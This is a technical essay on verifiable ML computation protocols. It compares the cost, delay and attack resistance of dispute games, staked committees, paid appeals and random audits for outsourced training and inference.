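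For the example run, T_m is 53 hours and a round lasts 69 hours, so the same 44 rounds would take about 126 days. But K = 21 suits a protocol whose moves take little time. When every round includes 53 hours of computing, fewer and longer rounds reduce the total delay. With K = 5, a round lasts 120 hours, and the strategy that Nehab and colleagues identify as the most damaging produces 17 rounds, or about 85 days. Storing more checkpoints reduces the delay even more. With 100 checkpoints, T_m falls to about ten hours, and the original K = 21 gives 48 days.

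Nehab and colleagues also propose a version that measures how long each claim has been unresponsive instead of counting demotions. It needs only one grace period per round. If the number of rounds stays the same, as they conjecture but haven't proved, the 85 days would fall to 61.

Dave does worst when there are few attackers. A single Sybil that stalls in every match survives until its last permitted demotion. With K = 21, it delays the example run by 21 rounds, or 60 days, for the price of one bond. With K = 5, the delay is 25 days, still longer than BoLD's maximum of 16 days. The best K can't be chosen in advance because it depends on the number of Sybils, which is unknown when the tournament starts.

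The demotions give a training defender some protection that the design didn't intend. If its GPU fails or it has too many matches to finish, it loses a round instead of the dispute. But each such loss uses up part of the allowance for censorship, so an attacker needs less censorship to eliminate the honest claim.

### Comparing the schedules

The table compares the schedules when 50 false challengers dispute the example run, with a slack of 5. The Ethereum figures use deadlines that include the week allowed for censorship, but they are for an attacker who only stalls.

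| Schedule | Opponents at once | GPUs needed with a private referee | Delay with a private referee | Delay on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1 | 110 days | 460 days |
| Tournament, groups of four | 3 | 1 | 6.6 days | 50 days (Dave with K = 5) |
| Parallel | 50 | 10, or 5 with reuse | 2.2 days | 9 days |

For a client acting as its own referee, the tournament seems the best choice unless the defender can easily get more GPUs. It finishes within a week and needs no extra hardware. On Ethereum, the parallel schedule is better for a flood of this size. The long clocks give the defender time to answer all 50 disputes with two GPUs even without reuse, and the result comes 41 days earlier.

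Nehab and colleagues reach a different conclusion for rollups. They estimate what an honest party would need to defeat an attacker that spends 3 million ether.

| Protocol | Bond | Expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ether | 3,000 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |

These figures come from a competitor, but BoLD's developers mostly agree with them. Alvarez and colleagues confirm that honest parties' fees grow in proportion to the number of false claims, and *Fraud Proof Protocols* also gives a total of about 4,000 ether for the one-level version. The one-week delay assumes no censorship, and a full week of censorship raises the limit to two weeks.

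The three-level version is more open to dispute. It starts with widely spaced states and moves to closer ones so that the parties don't have to hash every state in advance, and it requires additional bonds at each level. The figure of 461,539 ether corresponds to an attacker spending 6.5 times as much as the defender. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can force the attacker to spend ten times as much, in which case the defender would need 300,000 ether.

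Shoup mainly objects that Dave's 3-ether bond is too small for the delay it lets an attacker cause. In Dave's faster version, one false claim delays a rollup by an extra 1.75 days. If users were trying to withdraw a million ether, they would lose about 200 ether in interest. In a reply to a reader's question, he calculates a loss of only 1.4 ether for an average week and 24 ether if the attacker targets a single withdrawal of 100,000 ether. Whether 3 ether is enough therefore depends on how much ether users are waiting to withdraw.

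Holding up a newly trained $100 million model for 60 days costs about $820,000 in interest at a 5% rate. A bond that covers the defender's GPU time is larger, at $5.3 million with 20 checkpoints. But a developer that loses two months of sales to a competitor could lose far more than the interest.

None of these estimates includes GPU time. This hardly matters for the example run, where GPU time would cost at most $600. For the $100 million run, however, 20 false claims in 20 different stretches would cost the defender $105 million under either protocol.

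*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a design for systems that move funds between Bitcoin and other blockchains. It combines a tournament with parallel disputes. Parties with rival claims first eliminate one another until one is left. That party then faces all the challengers in rounds. The number of simultaneous disputes stays the same or grows from one round to the next. The party uses the bonds it wins in each round to pay for the next, so it needs only a small fixed sum to start.

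A defender that doubles its number of disputes each round would face 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 19 of its 50 challengers. Six rounds of 53 hours take 13 days. To finance this, each victory has to bring in at least twice the cost of a dispute, or about $27 in the example run. Even with the money, the defender may not find more GPUs. With only one GPU, it could run at most four disputes per round, and all 50 would take 14 rounds, or 31 days, compared with 110 days if it ran them one at a time. Doubling suits a defender that starts with little money but can rent hardware as it wins.

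### More than two providers in Verde

Arun and colleagues describe Verde for two providers. For more than two, they say only that the referee can run the two-party procedure iteratively or as a tournament, and that combining some steps would be more efficient.

With a handful of providers, the choice between running disputes in series and holding a tournament makes little difference. Both sides in Verde compute at the same time, and a dispute lasts at most 26 hours. If a client hires five providers and only one is honest, four disputes in series take up to 105 hours, while a tournament takes three rounds, or 79 hours. With 51 providers, the series takes up to 55 days and the tournament 6.6 days. But the client would have paid for the same training 51 times, so it has good reason to keep the number small. Floods of challenges become a serious problem if Verde is part of an open network where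 anyone can join a dispute without the client's approval.

Arun and colleagues also merge providers that claim the same output into one, but they don't say who defends the merged claim. Because Verde's providers reveal their earlier hashes only as the dispute proceeds, a dishonest provider could join the honest provider's claim and lose on purpose. To merge safely, the referee should require every provider to commit to its whole trace, then merge only those whose commitments match.

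The steps could be combined, because Verde's referee already receives a complete list of checkpoint hashes from each provider, and a list of 20 takes only 640 bytes. The referee could compare all 51 lists at once and begin with the earliest stretch where any two disagree. Every provider that still agrees at the start of that stretch would send finer hashes for it, until the referee had narrowed the disagreement to one operation. The referee would then run that operation once and eliminate every provider with a wrong output.

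Fifty Sybils with made-up hashes would all be eliminated at step 1, after the honest provider had done 5.26 GPU-hours of work. But Sybils that know the true hashes could deviate from them one at a time and force up to 50 separate passes. The referee could then switch to a tournament.

### Challenges to many results from one provider

When an attacker challenges different jobs, the defender can't reuse work from one challenge to answer another. Suppose a provider has 50 GPUs, each completing one example run after another. With a challenge window of one week, 84 results are open to challenge at any time. Answering challenges to all of them takes 442 GPU-hours. At a slack of 5 and with no allowance for censorship, the provider needs 17 GPUs, about a third of its capacity, for a little over a day.

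In general, a provider whose GPUs are always busy needs the fraction

W / (s × L)

of them to answer a flood against every open result, where W is the challenge window and L the length of a run. The number of checkpoints cancels out, because storing more of them shortens the work and the deadline equally.

A challenger that has to repeat a run on slow hardware needs a window of s × L. If the provider's moves get the same slack, the fraction is 1, and a flood would occupy all of the provider's GPUs until the deadline. To keep doing its normal work, the provider needs more slack for its moves than the window gives challengers for theirs.

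Short jobs are far more exposed. If each run takes one hour and the window is a week, the fraction is 33.6, so the provider would need almost 34 times its hardware. This is because every GPU has 168 results open to challenge and only 16 minutes to defend them. A minimum deadline of one hour would solve this for small fine-tuning jobs where the provider can store every state. With 200 steps per run, each answer requires an 18-second rerun, and one GPU can complete all 168 reruns in 50 minutes.

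An attacker can profit from a flood of challenges if the provider misses deadlines. Suppose that the provider with 84 open results can free only ten GPUs. It answers 50 challenges in time and loses the other 34, although all its results are correct. With a bond of $1,000 behind each result, it forfeits $34,000, along with its payment for those jobs. The attacker loses 50 bonds of $10 and pays $168 in fees. If a winning challenger receives half of the loser's bond, the attacker collects $17,000 after spending $668. If the share is 1%, the attacker collects $340 and loses money overall, but the provider loses just as much as before.

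If the provider divided its GPU time equally among the disputes, each would get only 60% of the time it needs, and the provider would lose all 84 bonds. It should instead finish some disputes before starting others, beginning with those that have the most money at stake. Better still, it could rent seven more GPUs for 26 hours, which costs about $370 at $2 per GPU-hour. An exhaustion attack therefore works against a solvent provider only if the provider can't find suitable GPUs in time.

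Defending takes even less computation if the provider hashes every step during training. Against made-up claims, the provider reruns only the first step of each job, so one GPU could deal with all 84 challenges in about an hour. To cause more work, the attacker would have to compute true hashes for each job separately, which would take about as much GPU time as the defender uses. An attacker challenging a single result can instead compute the hashes once and share them among all its Sybils.

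Referees can also make a flood of challenges more expensive. *Fraud Proof Protocols* describes a rule from BoLD under which the first claim in a dispute requires a basic bond, the second requires twice that, the third three times, and so on. If the same rule applied to all open challenges against one provider, with a basic bond of $13.50, then 84 challenges would require about $48,000 instead of $1,100. But the rule would also protect a provider that had cheated on 84 jobs. The last honest customer would have to deposit $1,134 to dispute a $200 job, and the provider could use Sybils to file the cheapest challenges first.

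Extending the deadline in proportion to the number of open disputes would help an overloaded provider without charging challengers more. But a dishonest provider could challenge its own results to gain time against a real challenger. The referee could limit this by capping the total extension and making every challenger forfeit enough to cover the delay it causes.

A flood of challenges against an inference provider would use up its money for fees, or keep its moves out of the crowded Ethereum blocks, long before it used up its GPUs. A dispute in TAO uses about 2 million gas, so a block of 30 million gas has room for 15. Even if Ethereum processed nothing else, it could handle only 108,000 disputes a day. Recomputing that many one-second inferences would take the provider up to 37 GPU-hours, worth about $74. Its half of the fees would be $216,000, and the attacker would pay about as much.

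## Replacing the dispute game with committees or random audits

A flood of challenges is effective in a dispute game because every challenge can force the defender to compute. Several newer designs give the checking to other people or fix the amount of it in advance. A committee may rerun a disputed job and vote on the result, or a random draw may select the jobs to check. The defender then has few moves to make, and an attacker has to exhaust the checkers instead.

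### Committees that rerun the whole job

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference service secured by EigenLayer, which lets people who have staked ether on Ethereum pledge the same stake to other services. An operator runs a request, signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. During the challenge window, anyone can file a full challenge. The protocol draws a committee at random, favouring members with larger stakes. Each member reruns the request inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps the user's prompt private and can prove which software it is running. Members vote on whether their output matches the operator's byte for byte. If at least two thirds find a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses stake, and the committee's majority output replaces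 the original.

Outputs match byte for byte only if everyone uses the same type of GPU. In 10,000 runs on H100s, Alves and colleagues found no differences, but outputs from an A100 never matched those from an H100. Their deterministic software slowed inference by only 1.8%.

When a committee decides a challenge, an honest operator has nothing to compute and no deadline to miss. Instead, each of the committee's k members redoes the whole job. In a Verde dispute, a defender with N checkpoints redoes only 1/(N − 1) of the job, so the committee does k(N − 1) times as much work as that defender, or 171 times as much with nine members and 20 checkpoints.

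EigenAI handles only inference, but the table applies its rule to the example run, priced at $2 per GPU-hour. The last two columns give the chance that a committee rejects a correct result because too many of its members are dishonest, assuming the protocol draws members independently.

| Committee size | Work per false challenge | Cost | Wrong rejection, 10% of stake dishonest | Wrong rejection, one third dishonest |
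|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 GPU-hours | $600 | 2.8% | 26% |
| 9 | 900 GPU-hours | $1,800 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 21 | 2,100 GPU-hours | $4,200 | 0.06% | 40% |

Alves and colleagues assume that at least two thirds of the stake is honest. If the honest share is exactly two thirds, a random committee will often have a smaller honest share, and making the committee larger doesn't help. Dishonest members also have a reason to vote against a correct result, because the protocol shares the operator's forfeited stake between the challenger and the committee. As a last resort, stakers could agree to split off a corrected version of the system's history, but they would hardly do this to fix one chatbot answer.

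For a one-second inference, nine committee members use nine GPU-seconds, worth half a cent. If each member needs a minute to start the enclave and load the model, the cost rises to about 30 cents. That is much less than the $4 in fees for a TAO dispute on Ethereum, although filing a challenge and recording the votes would add fees to the committee's cost. A committee is therefore a reasonable choice for inference but a poor one for training. It would also take 100 hours to reach a verdict on training, while two providers playing Verde's game could reach one in about five.

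The forfeited stake pays for the committee's work only when a challenge succeeds, and Alves and colleagues describe no deposit or penalty for the challenger. A griefer could therefore make every member rerun job after job for the price of filing the challenges. To prevent this, the challenger's deposit would have to cover k reruns, which is affordable for an inference but would be $1,800 for the example run with nine members. Alves and colleagues also set no committee size and report no measured cost for a challenge.

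EigenAI also has a cheaper "light audit", in which a user asks a few randomly chosen members to rerun a request. These members can't take anyone's stake, so a false accusation does no direct harm. Alves and colleagues suggest paying for these audits with small bounties from usage fees.

### Paid appeals

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has several verifiers check every inference, whether or not anyone objects. Public randomness assigns the provider and the verifiers, so an attacker can't choose whom to burden. A provider whose result the verifiers reject can appeal once to a larger committee.

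Wang and colleagues give an example of suitable payments, in arbitrary units. An accepted provider earns 6, and a rejected one loses 2. An appeal costs 8, which the provider gets back if it wins, so it ends up with 6 after a successful appeal and −10 after a failed one. If q is the probability of winning, appealing is worthwhile when

6q − 10(1 − q) > −2, or q > 1/2

An honest provider should appeal and a dishonest one should not, as long as the larger committee is more likely to be right than wrong. This requires an honest majority among all verifiers but not in every small committee.

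The required size of the second committee depends heavily on what share of verifiers are honest. For a 99% chance of the right verdict, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 15 members if 90% of verifiers are honest, 37 if 75% are, and 231 if 60% are. The formula is conservative, so smaller committees might be enough.

In the example, each verifier who agrees with the verdict earns 6, so 15 of them can earn 90, while the failed appeal brings in only 8. Someone else has to pay the difference, and a provider willing to lose 8 can cause over ten times that much expense. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that a provider that loses its appeal should bear the cost of the extra round. Raising the fee to 90 would achieve this without discouraging honest providers, because appealing would be worthwhile if q exceeded 92%, and for an honest provider it is 99%.

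Any verifier can also demand the second round, and Wang and colleagues set no fee for this, which is a larger gap in the rules. If 10% of verifiers are dishonest and each job has three, 27% of jobs have at least one dishonest verifier who could demand it. If the second round is held for all of those jobs, a second committee of 15 adds an average of four checks per job to the three already planned. Charging verifiers the same fee as providers would be a simple fix.

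### Checking a text in one pass

These checks take much less GPU time than generating the text. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs its own pass through the model. A verifier already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass. Gensyn's Verde proposes the same shortcut for inference.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% as much computation as the inference. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. Three verifiers would together take about 8% of the inference time. The shortcut could also help an EigenAI committee if the single pass reproduces the operator's output exactly. The committee's nine members would then together use less than a quarter of the original GPU time.

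A verifier has to check the output tokens as well as the intermediate results. A dishonest provider could write the text with a small model and then run it through the large one once, which would produce genuine intermediate results for the wrong text. Wang and colleagues therefore have verifiers check that the large model would have produced those tokens. If the provider samples tokens from the model's probabilities, it also has to fix the random seed in advance.

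To catch lazy verifiers, VeriLLM makes each one commit to its intermediate results before it sees the provider's. A contract then requires a random sample of these results. If a tenth of a verifier's results are wrong, the chance that a sample of 70 includes none of them is less than one in a thousand.

Recording all this for one job took about 800,000 gas, which Wang and colleagues calculate would cost $0.0032 on Optimism, a rollup with very low fees. At the Ethereum prices used earlier, it would cost $1.60. A TAO dispute uses 2 million gas, but only when someone objects, so TAO's disputes use less gas per job on average unless more than 40% of jobs are disputed.

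### Committees for the final operation

TAO's committee does far less work than EigenAI's, because it reruns only the last operation. If that operation accounts for 5% of a forward pass, nine members together do less than half a pass. Yao and colleagues note that members can therefore have much less computing power than the provider.

The check against the worst-case rounding error takes less computation, but it can only show that a provider cheated, not that it was honest, because a small deliberate change may also fall within the limit. Yao and colleagues tested this by searching for changes that would alter a model's answer without being detected. Against the worst-case limit, they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, depending on how unlikely the target answer initially was. Against the committee's tighter tolerances, they never succeeded, even when they tripled the tolerances.

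In TAO, an honest provider's output always passes the worst-case check, so a false challenger can always then demand a committee vote. The vote needs little computation, but the provider still has to play every round that precedes it. The committee therefore reduces the referee's work but leaves the provider as exposed to floods of false challenges as before. It also needs an honest majority. If 10% of candidates are dishonest, a three-member committee has a dishonest majority 2.8% of the time.

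Users could pay for random audits of TAO's results through a fee on each job, so checking wouldn't depend on volunteers. Rerunning 1% of jobs would add about 1% to computing costs. But a provider that cheats on one job would face only a 1% chance of an audit, so the penalty would have to be 99 times its gain to deter it.

### Assigned providers and random intervals

Gensyn assigns two providers to each Verde task, so there can be only one dispute per job, and the defender in the example run never has to do more than 5.26 GPU-hours of extra work. But outsiders can't object, even if they know someone tampered with the training data. If 10% of providers are dishonest and the client picks two at random, both are dishonest in 1% of jobs, and they could agree on a false result.

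To avoid paying for it twice, Gensyn proposes that one provider does all the training and saves checkpoints, while the other repeats only one interval between consecutive checkpoints. The blockchain picks the interval at random after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints. With 20 intervals, checking the example run takes 5 GPU-hours instead of 100. If the results differ, the two providers play the usual dispute game within that interval.

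Suppose that the trainer falsifies one interval and trains honestly from the resulting state. The other 19 intervals will all pass an audit, so one random audit has a 1 in 20 chance of catching it. Alves and colleagues write the expected gain from cheating as

(1 − π)G − πS

where π is the probability of a check, G the gain and S the penalty. With π = 1/20, the penalty must exceed 19G. If the cheat keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 20G.

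| Intervals audited out of 20 | GPU time | Chance of catching one false interval | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 5 | 25 hours | 25% | 3 times |
| 10 | 50 hours | 50% | Equal to the gain |
| 19 | 95 hours | 95% | 5% of the gain |

Random audits work well against laziness. Skipping one interval of the example run saves the trainer $10, so a penalty of $200, the cost of the whole run, is enough. With 100 intervals, each interval's chance of being audited falls to 1%, but skipping one also saves only 1% of the work, so the penalty stays at about $200. The client can use shorter intervals to make audits cheaper without raising the penalty.

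Sabotage is harder to deter, because its value doesn't depend on the length of the interval. If planting a backdoor is worth $1 million to an attacker and takes no more than one interval, the penalty has to be about $20 million with 20 intervals and $100 million with 100. Gensyn says only that the penalty should far exceed the payment for the job, and gives no figure for the penalty or the number of intervals. The penalty for sabotage has to reflect the attacker's potential gain, which may be unrelated to the payment.

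### Penalties for repeated cheating

The formula above treats each job as a separate decision. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that this can be misleading when a provider that is caught loses only part of its stake and carries on. Each penalty shrinks the stake and therefore the next penalty, while the saving from cheating stays the same. To deter such a provider, the expected penalty on the original stake has to exceed the saving by a factor of at least

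1 + δcα/(1 − δ)

where c is the probability of an audit, α the share of the stake that the provider loses, and δ roughly the probability that it stays in business for another day. With c = 1%, α = 20% and δ = 95%, the stake must be at least 3.8% larger than the one-job formula suggests. The correction grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider who always cheats would earn 5.4% to 8.2% more than an honest one in EigenAI, and 2.6% to 3.9% more in VeriLLM. These figures seem too high, because the paper's formula gives 0.5% to 1.5% with the rates above and savings of 15% to 40% of the fee. The rates are also uncertain, since Alves and colleagues leave the size of penalties to a later decision, and VeriLLM assigns verifiers to every job instead of a random few.

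Taking the whole stake at the first offence solves the problem, and it made cheating very unprofitable in Shang and colleagues' simulations. But an honest provider that fails an audit by mistake also loses its whole stake. This is a serious drawback, because VeriLLM's test flags 1.9% of honest results.

### Earnings as collateral

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which people sell inference on their own GPUs without first depositing a large stake. The market holds back each payment for a period such as seven days. A worker caught cheating loses all unpaid earnings and any bond.

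After the worker has delivered its result, a public random number decides whether an auditor will rerun the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so an attacker can't direct audits at a rival. The audited worker does no extra work, and the client can use the result immediately because only the payment has to wait. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

where p is the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects cheating, B the bond, E the unpaid earnings and g the gain. With a 1 in 20 chance of an audit and perfect detection, the worker needs 20 times the gain at stake.

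Busy workers have more unpaid earnings to lose, so the market can audit a smaller share of their jobs. Lin and Zhang calculate that with a seven-day payment delay, a 90% detection rate and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 reruns per worker per day are enough, whether the worker handles 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

New workers have no earnings to lose, so the market always audits their first job and then gradually audits less. In the example, however, a new worker's bond is only 11% of one payment, so an attacker could register many Sybils, have each return nonsense for its first job, and forfeit the bonds. If a rerun costs as much as the payment for a job, the market loses about nine times as much as the attacker. The market also tests new workers before admitting them, which should raise the attacker's costs somewhat.

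The design also needs accurate audits. If an audit wrongly flags an honest worker with probability f, the worker loses a share pfE/r of its income on average, where r is the payment per job. With no bond, deterrence requires p to be at least g/(dE), so the share is at least

(f/d) × (g/r)

Neither a longer delay nor a busier market reduces this. Suppose workers tolerate losing 1% of their payment, cheating saves the full payment, and the chance of catching a cheater, d, is 90%. Then the chance of wrongly penalizing an honest worker, f, can be at most 0.9%. VeriLLM's rate of 1.9% would be too high unless appeals corrected more than half of the errors.

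For training, the constant number of audits is much less attractive, because each one can take days. A provider that completes one 100-hour run after another has only 1.68 payments outstanding in a seven-day window. To deter it from skipping whole runs, the market would have to repeat about 60% of them, even with perfect detection. If each audit instead repeated one random interval out of 20, the market would still have to audit about 60% of runs, but each audit would take 5 hours and the total computation would rise by only 3%. This would deter the provider from skipping a single interval as well as from skipping the whole run.

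The threat of losing unpaid earnings can't deter a worker that gains far more from a false answer than from skipping the computation. Lin and Zhang count only the saved computation as the gain from cheating. A worker paid a fraction of a cent to judge a $1 million insurance claim could easily earn more from a bribe than it would lose.

### Proofs for the last step

Ending the game with a proof of the final step, as in Dave, would replace the committee and remove the need for an honest majority. Alves and colleagues say that proving one pass through a large language model takes minutes to hours, even with specialised hardware, but that proving a single operation is much more manageable. Arun and colleagues say that proving takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original.

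| Disputed operation | Time to run it | Time to prove it | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a one-second inference | 0.01 seconds | 100 seconds | 6 cents |
| 1% of a training step in the example run | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes | $2.50 |

Even if proving took ten times as long, a client could accept that for a disputed training run. The greater difficulty is that, as Yao and colleagues point out, current proof systems for machine learning can neither follow the exact order in which a GPU adds numbers nor accept a range of results. Software that fixes the order, such as RepOps, would leave only one correct result, but someone would still have to build a proof system that reproduces the software's rounding.

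If the defender has to supply the proof, fifty disputes over the example run would add 62.5 GPU-hours of proving to the 263 hours of other work. Making the accuser prove the error would be better, since nobody can prove an error in a correct result. VeriLLM includes a version of this, in which a single verifier can overturn a verdict by proving that the provider broke the model's rules. But the proof may have to cover a long stretch of the computation, and VeriLLM itself says that such proofs often take hours per inference. Narrowing the dispute to one operation first would make the accuser's proof practical, but it would also bring back the multi-round game and its deadlines.

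### Bounded work or certain detection

Each design limits the work an attacker can cause by relying on something the dispute game doesn't need.

| Design | Who can trigger extra work | Work from one false accusation | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | Anyone | A full rerun by each committee member | Two thirds of stake honest, trusted hardware |
| VeriLLM | The rejected provider or any verifier | One pass by each member of a larger committee | Honest majority of all verifiers |
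| TAO | Anyone | The whole game, then one operation per member | Honest majority of the committee |
| Gensyn's interval audits | The assigned verifier | One game within one interval | Penalties, and a verifier that does the check |
| Lin and Zhang | New workers, through their first jobs | One rerun by an auditor | Honest auditors, few false flags |

Giving up certainty seems worthwhile for ordinary inference. A user loses little from one wrong chatbot answer, and random audits cost far less than taking each disagreement to Ethereum. A committee is a better choice when a large sum depends on a single answer, because it checks that particular answer.

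For training, interval audits are a cheap way to keep providers from skipping work, but they give the client of a $100 million run only a 5% chance of discovering one sabotaged interval. A client with that much at stake should also keep the dispute game available, so that anyone who finds evidence of tampering can post a bond and force the provider to defend the disputed step.
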